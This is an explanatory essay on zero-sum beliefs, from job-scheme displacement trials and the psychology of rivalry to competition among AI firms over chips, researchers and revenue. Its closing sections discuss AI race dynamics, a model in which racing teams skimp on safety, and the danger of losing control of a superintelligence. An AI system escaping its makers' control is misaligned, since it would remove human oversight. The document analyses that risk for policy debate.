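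An ordinary trial can't show whether a zero-sum belief is correct. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers who get help and 100 who don't, and 40 in each group would have found work without the scheme. If the scheme only moves two jobs to the helped group from the other, 42 people in the helped group find work and 38 in the other do. The gap of four looks like a benefit, even though 80 people find work with or without the scheme.

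Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, avoided this problem by randomising twice. They sorted 235 local employment areas into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to offer the scheme to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible job seekers, with one area at each level. They then randomly chose who in each area would get an offer. They could then compare people who got no offer in areas with the scheme with people in areas where nobody got one. If the first group did worse, that would be displacement, a loss to people outside the scheme caused by the gains of those inside it.

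All the job seekers were under 30, had at least two years of higher education and had struggled to find work for six months or more. The main analysis covers 11,806 of them who did not report having a job at the start. After eight months, those offered the scheme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who were not. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas without the scheme, so most of the apparent benefit was displacement. The remaining 0.4 points could easily have been chance, and the gains had disappeared by twelve months.

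The amount of displacement depends on how employers respond when people search harder for work. Nobody loses out if firms open new vacancies as fast as job seekers fill the old ones, but if the number of jobs is fixed, every job that the scheme helps one person get is a job that someone else doesn't. Most labour markets are somewhere in between. The model used by Crépon and colleagues predicts more displacement where work is scarce, because people there are unemployed for lack of jobs rather than lack of searching.

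The results fit this prediction. The researchers found clear displacement among people looking for work in depressed areas after the 2008 recession began, and none elsewhere. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, people in these very competitive markets who were not offered the scheme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas without it. So the belief that "they are taking our jobs" could be roughly right about this scheme in one town and wrong in another.

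The evidence has weaknesses. The overall loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The losses were clear for men but not for women, and the researchers have no solid explanation for this. They also did not find that losses grew as an area offered the scheme to more people. This may be because eligible graduates made up only 19 per cent of young job seekers on average, so offering the scheme to 75 per cent of them instead of 25 per cent raised the share of all young job seekers who were offered it by less than ten points.

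The study also had no data on ineligible people, such as those with less education, who may have lost jobs too. In occupations where graduates compete mostly with each other, the loss of fixed-term jobs was about three times as large as in the whole sample. This suggests that in other occupations the losses were spread over people the study did not follow. Only 35 per cent of those with an offer enrolled, so those who did may have gained more than the average suggests.

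Other studies have had mixed results. Crépon and colleagues cite an evaluation of a British scheme for young unemployed people that found no significant effect on nonparticipants, and a Danish trial that found hints of large losses among them.

### Beliefs that run in one direction

Anyone can check whether a zero-sum belief is consistent, without running an experiment. A zero-sum relation is symmetrical, so if Ana loses whenever Ben gains, Ben must lose whenever Ana gains. *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs* (Roberts and Davidai, 2022) reports seven studies in which people more readily believed that others succeed at their expense than that they succeed at others' expense. Americans tended to think that China's gains hurt the United States, but that American gains help everyone, including China. Republicans and Democrats held similar views of each other.

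A belief that harm runs only one way isn't always wrong. A factory that pollutes a river can harm a fishery downstream without being harmed by it. But the parties in these studies often made the same complaint about each other, and they can't all be right. The asymmetry also disappeared when people judged how other parties affect one another. It was stronger among people who felt threatened, and reassuring them about their own side's strengths removed it. Reassurance doesn't change how China's growth affects American incomes, so a belief that reassurance can remove is probably not based on the economics.

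The same check helps with a dispute about political surveys. Davidai and Ongis (2019), in *The politics of zero-sum thinking*, found that both liberals and conservatives see life as zero-sum when it suits them. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to agree that the easier it is for black students to get into college, the harder it is for white students. Liberals were more likely to agree when the two groups in the statement were swapped.

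The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Left must quit its zero-sum thinking* objects that if a college admits only 1,000 applicants, the original statement is true. This is a fair point about a single college, though a country can build more colleges over time. But if the limit on places makes the original statement true, it also makes the reversed statement true, so someone who accepts only one of them is not reasoning from the number of places.

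A zero-sum belief can be symmetric and still be wrong. A student at Guelph might think that her high grade takes one away from a classmate and that his takes one away from her, and both beliefs would be false.

### Missing real rivalry

People also make the opposite mistake and overlook competition that exists. The average rank in a group stays the same, so rises and falls must balance, though many small rises can offset one big fall. *What Goes Up Apparently Needn't Come Down* (Davidai and Gilovich, 2015) reports eight studies in which people nevertheless thought a rise was more likely than a fall. They judged classroom performance, business schools and American basketball and football teams this way, including when they had no stake in the outcome.

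People may think about how much the team in question wants to improve, and less about everyone else, but motivation cannot be the whole explanation. In a follow-up reported in *The tide that lifts all focal boats*, Davidai and Gilovich (2016) found the same tendency in rankings of places by temperature and rainfall, even though a city can't try to become rainier.

People can lose money by neglecting their rivals. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, let people choose whether to enter contests that depended on skill or chance. Too many entered when skill decided the outcome, especially if they had signed up for the experiment knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have forgotten that the others had signed up for the same reason and also thought themselves skilled.

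This mistake has limits. Collins recounts in *Overconfidence* that later work by Moore and colleagues found too many entrants when an industry looked easy and too few when it looked hard. Both results make sense if people mostly consider their own abilities and give little thought to whether other entrants will find the industry just as easy or hard.

People may also recognise a rivalry correctly but avoid it even when competing would benefit them. *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations* (Davidai, White and Gregorich, 2022) reports an experiment in which 506 people chose between two lotteries. In the first, each player had a separate, even chance of winning or losing a dollar. In the second, one player won a dollar from the other. When both lotteries had even odds, 80 per cent chose the separate one. When the shared lottery gave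 them a 90 per cent chance of winning, 55 per cent still turned it down, although its average value was 80 cents and that of the separate one was zero.

The researchers attribute this to fear of conflict. But turning the money down is not necessarily an error of judgement, because some people may not want to take a dollar from a stranger who will probably lose. Another of the studies asked people which workplace negotiation they would rather join. People who mostly look after themselves were averse to the zero-sum one, though less so than people who generally favour others, which suggests that kindness explains only part of the effect.

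### When do accurate beliefs win out?

If mistakes in both directions hurt the people who make them, people with more accurate beliefs should do better, and others might copy them. Gavrilets and Seabright (2025), in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, built a mathematical model to find out when this happens. In the model, people meet in pairs, and each situation is either zero-sum or positive-sum, meaning that cooperation can increase the total. They compete if they think the situation is zero-sum and cooperate if they think it is positive-sum.

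There are two types of people. Pessimists recognise every zero-sum situation but sometimes mistake a positive-sum one for zero-sum. Optimists make the reverse mistake. If both types make their mistake with the same probability *d*, and people meet at random, the pessimists' average advantage is

(r₀ + r₁) × d × (2q − 1)

Here q is the share of situations that are zero-sum, and r₀ and r₁ reflect how much is at stake in zero-sum and positive-sum situations, respectively. The formula is positive when q is more than half, so pessimists spread when most situations are zero-sum, and optimists spread when most are positive-sum.

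If pessimists and optimists are not equally prone to their respective mistakes, the type that makes fewer errors overall spreads. Suppose 30 per cent of situations are zero-sum and the rest are positive-sum. Pessimists who mistake a fifth of the positive-sum situations for zero-sum ones are wrong 14 per cent of the time. Optimists who mistake two-fifths of the zero-sum situations for positive-sum ones are wrong 12 per cent of the time, so optimists spread.

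This changes when people mostly meet others like themselves. An optimist benefits from meeting another optimist, who always contributes when cooperation is beneficial and sometimes fails to compete when it isn't. If half of all people always meet their own type and the stakes are equal, optimists can take over even when almost three-quarters of situations are zero-sum. Their belief spreads because they tend to meet each other, even though it is less accurate than the pessimists' belief.

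Conformity can also protect a false belief. If people dislike disagreeing with those around them, a society may keep a zero-sum outlook from harder times after conditions have improved. Persuasion can have a similar effect. In the model, a media company could make money by promoting a zero-sum view and bringing together an audience that shares it. The authors suggest Fox News as a possible example, but they do not test the model against data on its viewers.

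The model assumes that people who misjudge a situation do worse as a result, and that others can see who is doing well. When zero-sum and positive-sum situations are about equally common and people meet at random, neither belief gives its holders much of an advantage, and even a weak wish to fit in can sustain the less accurate one.

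## Are computing power, AI researchers and market share fixed pies?

AI companies compete for computing power, researchers and customers. Computing power is close to a fixed pie within any one year, but not over several. Few people know how to build the most advanced models, though their number can grow and their knowledge can spread. Market shares add up to 100 per cent whatever happens to sales.

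### Computing power

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia. Supply can't rise quickly when demand jumps, because a chip factory takes years to build and only a few firms make the fast memory the chips need. The finished chips then need a building with cooling and a great deal of electricity. The research group Epoch AI tracks one of China's largest sites by satellite, and its *Huawei Horinger* estimates that buildings there took about two years to go from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation.

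In the short run, the supply of computing power is nearly fixed, like that of the beaches and leading jobs Hirsch described, so one buyer's order can delay another's. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because customers at home already wanted more than it could supply. Buyers abroad therefore have to wait or go elsewhere.

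Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hit the same limit early in 2026. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) recounts that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but grew at an eightyfold annual rate in the first quarter, so it capped how much its customers could use. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, to get capacity quickly, the company later paid significantly more for short-term computing power than it did under its multi-year contracts. The company gave this as the main reason for its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million.

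Over several years, however, the supply of computing power is not fixed. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter doubles every nine months. A company that misses out this spring may be able to buy more next year than it originally wanted.

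Companies whose share of the total shrank have also gained computing power. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Everyone else's share fell from 37 to 29 per cent. But at 3.3 times a year, the total would have grown about eightfold in that time, leaving everyone else with about six times as much computing power as before.

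Rivals can make deals even over this year's supply of computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI division makes the competing chatbot Grok. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier. *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic lifted some of its usage caps with the deal. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX computing by 2029, though it can cancel after early 2027. Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month.

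Both sides gain from these deals, just as the brother and sister could both gain by swapping books and records, because the chips were worth more to a company that was turning customers away than to one that wasn't. But SpaceX gives something up, because a chip that is answering Claude's users can't train Grok at the same time. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine while renting brings in more than half of SpaceX's money. A smaller developer that wanted the same chips gets nothing from these deals.

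### When the aim is a lead

Making more chips for everyone will not satisfy a competitor who wants more computing power than the others have. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That would have roughly matched the largest AI data centre in the world in August 2024, a Google site with the equivalent of about 80,000 by Epoch AI's estimate. But by November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Horinger had only about 7 per cent of its capacity.

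Horinger's capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents is what matters to a business that uses it to run a customer service chatbot, but a government that wants to lead the world in AI cares more about how that compares with the largest site. Horinger has 7 per cent of the record capacity, and that share can fall even while Horinger grows. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would be more than four times higher by early 2028, and Horinger's share would have fallen to about 3 per cent.

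What happens at one site may not hold for a whole country, and Huawei's overall position may improve. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-speed memory will shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory will rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total output of roughly 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028, so Huawei would halve the gap but remain very far behind.

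Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to US export controls. Such controls can succeed without adding to the American chip supply, because their purpose is to keep the US ahead of China. Whether they make Americans better off depends on what that lead is worth.

### Researchers

The contest for researchers became famous in 2025, when Meta tried to catch up with its competitors by hiring from them. In June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses. In July, The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then received an offer of about twice as much.

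Pay like this makes sense if few people can do the job and employers can't wait for more to learn it. The pool is small partly because researchers learn to train the largest models by doing it, and only a handful of companies can afford to train them. For those companies, competing for any one researcher this year is win-lose, since Deitke could not work full-time for two of them. The pay itself is a transfer from Meta's shareholders to the researcher rather than a waste, just as a high house price goes to the seller.

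The pool of AI researchers can grow within a few years, because companies can train physicists and programmers, and high pay encourages students to enter the field. The number of people in the top hundred won't grow, so a company that hires only from that group will always be taking someone from a rival or a university. But it may not need to hire from that group if the thousandth-best researcher is good enough for most of the work.

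When a researcher changes jobs, her working hours go to the new employer and the old one loses them. Her knowledge is different. Suppose she has found a way to cut the cost of training a model by a tenth. After she moves, both companies can use it. Her old employer has lost its cost advantage but not the method, and customers of both may benefit. (If she signed a confidentiality agreement and keeps to it, less of this will happen.)

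The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that such moves helped Silicon Valley thrive, and that they were easier there because California's courts would not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer later found, in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. This supports Gilson's claim about mobility, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge the employees took with them. A company that expects departing employees to take its discoveries to competitors may also spend less on research or keep more of it secret.

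Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024). Students at the affected universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raise less money. So hiring that looks like a transfer between employers can also reduce the number of people who enter the field later.

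Human researchers might also become less of a bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as a plan built around AI that improves AI. If that works, a company could run as many artificial researchers as its chips allow, and the contest for talent would become another contest for computing power.

### Market share

Suppose one company has 60 per cent of a market with total sales of 100. A year later the market has grown to 400 and the company's share has dropped to 40 per cent. It has lost a third of its share, but its sales have risen from 60 to 160.

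Something very similar happened to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg, puts this at about 2.6 times the figure a year earlier, which implies about $3.8 billion then. Anthropic's revenue went from $1.4 billion to $17 billion over the same period. If these two companies were the whole market, the shares would be:

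| Quarter | OpenAI, $ billion | Anthropic, $ billion | Total, $ billion | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 73% |
| Second, 2026 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 18.3 | 37% |
| Third, 2026 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 37% |

OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue halved in a year when its own revenue more than doubled. In the latest quarter, both companies' revenue grew by nearly half, and their shares of that total hardly changed.

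The companies count their revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own part of sales through some partners. That makes Anthropic look bigger by comparison, but it can't account for the change. Even if we halve both of Anthropic's yearly figures, OpenAI's share still falls from 85 to 54 per cent.

The rivalry is still real. A firm that wants only one AI supplier will choose one company over the other. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. That money went to Anthropic's customers in the form of lower prices.

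Market share can matter for practical reasons as well as pride. Companies spend much of their revenue on computing power, so the one with more revenue can outbid the others for this year's chips. If the cost of staying competitive rises with what rivals spend, a company can more than double its sales and still be in a weaker position than before. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the second and third quarters, although its revenue grew much faster.

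### Is being first a winner-take-all prize?

So far the AI business hasn't behaved like a contest with a single prize. OpenAI led Anthropic comfortably in revenue in the autumn of 2025 and trailed it a year later, and both are growing. The record for the largest data centre also keeps changing hands. People who expect a winner-take-all outcome can accept this, because their argument is about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

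If two companies' AIs both double in ability every eight months and one company is two months behind, the leader's AI will always be about 19 per cent more capable. But better AI might speed up the research, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before (eight months, then four, then two, and so on). In that case, after fifteen and a half months the leader's AI will have doubled five times, while its rival's will have doubled twice and be partway through a third doubling. The leader's AI will then be more than four times as capable, although the rival is still only two months behind. The acceleration can't continue forever, since experiments take time and chips run out, but it might last long enough for the leader to do something that others can't undo.

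The military version of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. If the first state to have it could disable its enemies' nuclear weapons, then finishing two months later might be no better than never finishing.

According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the argument holds only if the technology defeats nuclear deterrence and the jump in ability is sudden, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one.

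*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how such a prize could affect safety. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

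Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader takes care *s*, the other team can overtake by cutting its own care to just below *s* − *d*, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking pays when the first amount is larger, which happens when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. So the most care the leader can take without tempting its rival is

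*s* = *d*/*e*

or 1, if *d*/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader takes care of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60 per cent. If it is 0.2 or less, the leader can be as careful as it likes.

Extra teams can raise the danger in the full model as well. So can better information about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much care it must drop to get ahead. The contest isn't zero-sum even at full enmity, since a disaster leaves every team with nothing. But the single prize is an assumption of the model, and so is the idea that care only slows a team down. In an ordinary market, a reputation for safety may win customers.

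Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese national drive to reach superintelligence first, and that talk of a race between the United States and China could start one. The small size of Horinger doesn't prove him right, because export controls would slow China even if it were racing.

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the race for the sake of argument and conclude that racing is still a mistake. If superintelligence would give one state power over all the others, that state's rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. If the system could defeat a superpower's army, losing control of it would threaten its makers as well. Whoever controlled it would also have enough power at home to end democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over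 Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, such a war could also shrink the supply both sides are fighting over.

For these reasons they call the situation a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example of two rivals and a costly effort, each did better by making the effort whatever the other did. In a trust dilemma, a state prefers to hold back as long as the other side does too. These payoffs to one state illustrate the idea:

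| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 2 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections could give it that confidence. But the result depends on valuing racing alone at 7. A government that believes it can control superintelligence and get away with building it may put that value at 12. Racing is then better whatever the other state does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for thinking that such a government would be wrong, but it would still act on its belief.

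They are also optimistic about inspections because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That difference is doubtful, at least for the buildings. Cottier and Bye note that Horinger's servers suit both training large models and running them, and that the campus probably serves many kinds of user. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

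### Why agreed restraint is hard

The companies face a similar problem among themselves. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down alone.

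Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they allege the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to each company slowing down by its own choice.

That is awkward because the companies need the agreement. A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. But such an agreement can also hurt customers, as price-fixing does. This one would hurt subscribers if it only delayed better chatbots, but would benefit them and everyone else if it made a disaster less likely. The plaintiffs' lawyer also argues on safety grounds that private deals between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

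The plaintiffs still have to show that a few public statements amounted to an agreement, but the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make company lawyers nervous about discussing one. Amodei anticipated this problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated such talks "or at least enable[d]" them. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A law would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down, but not developers in China, so the US government would still have to decide how far it trusted the Chinese government to do the same.
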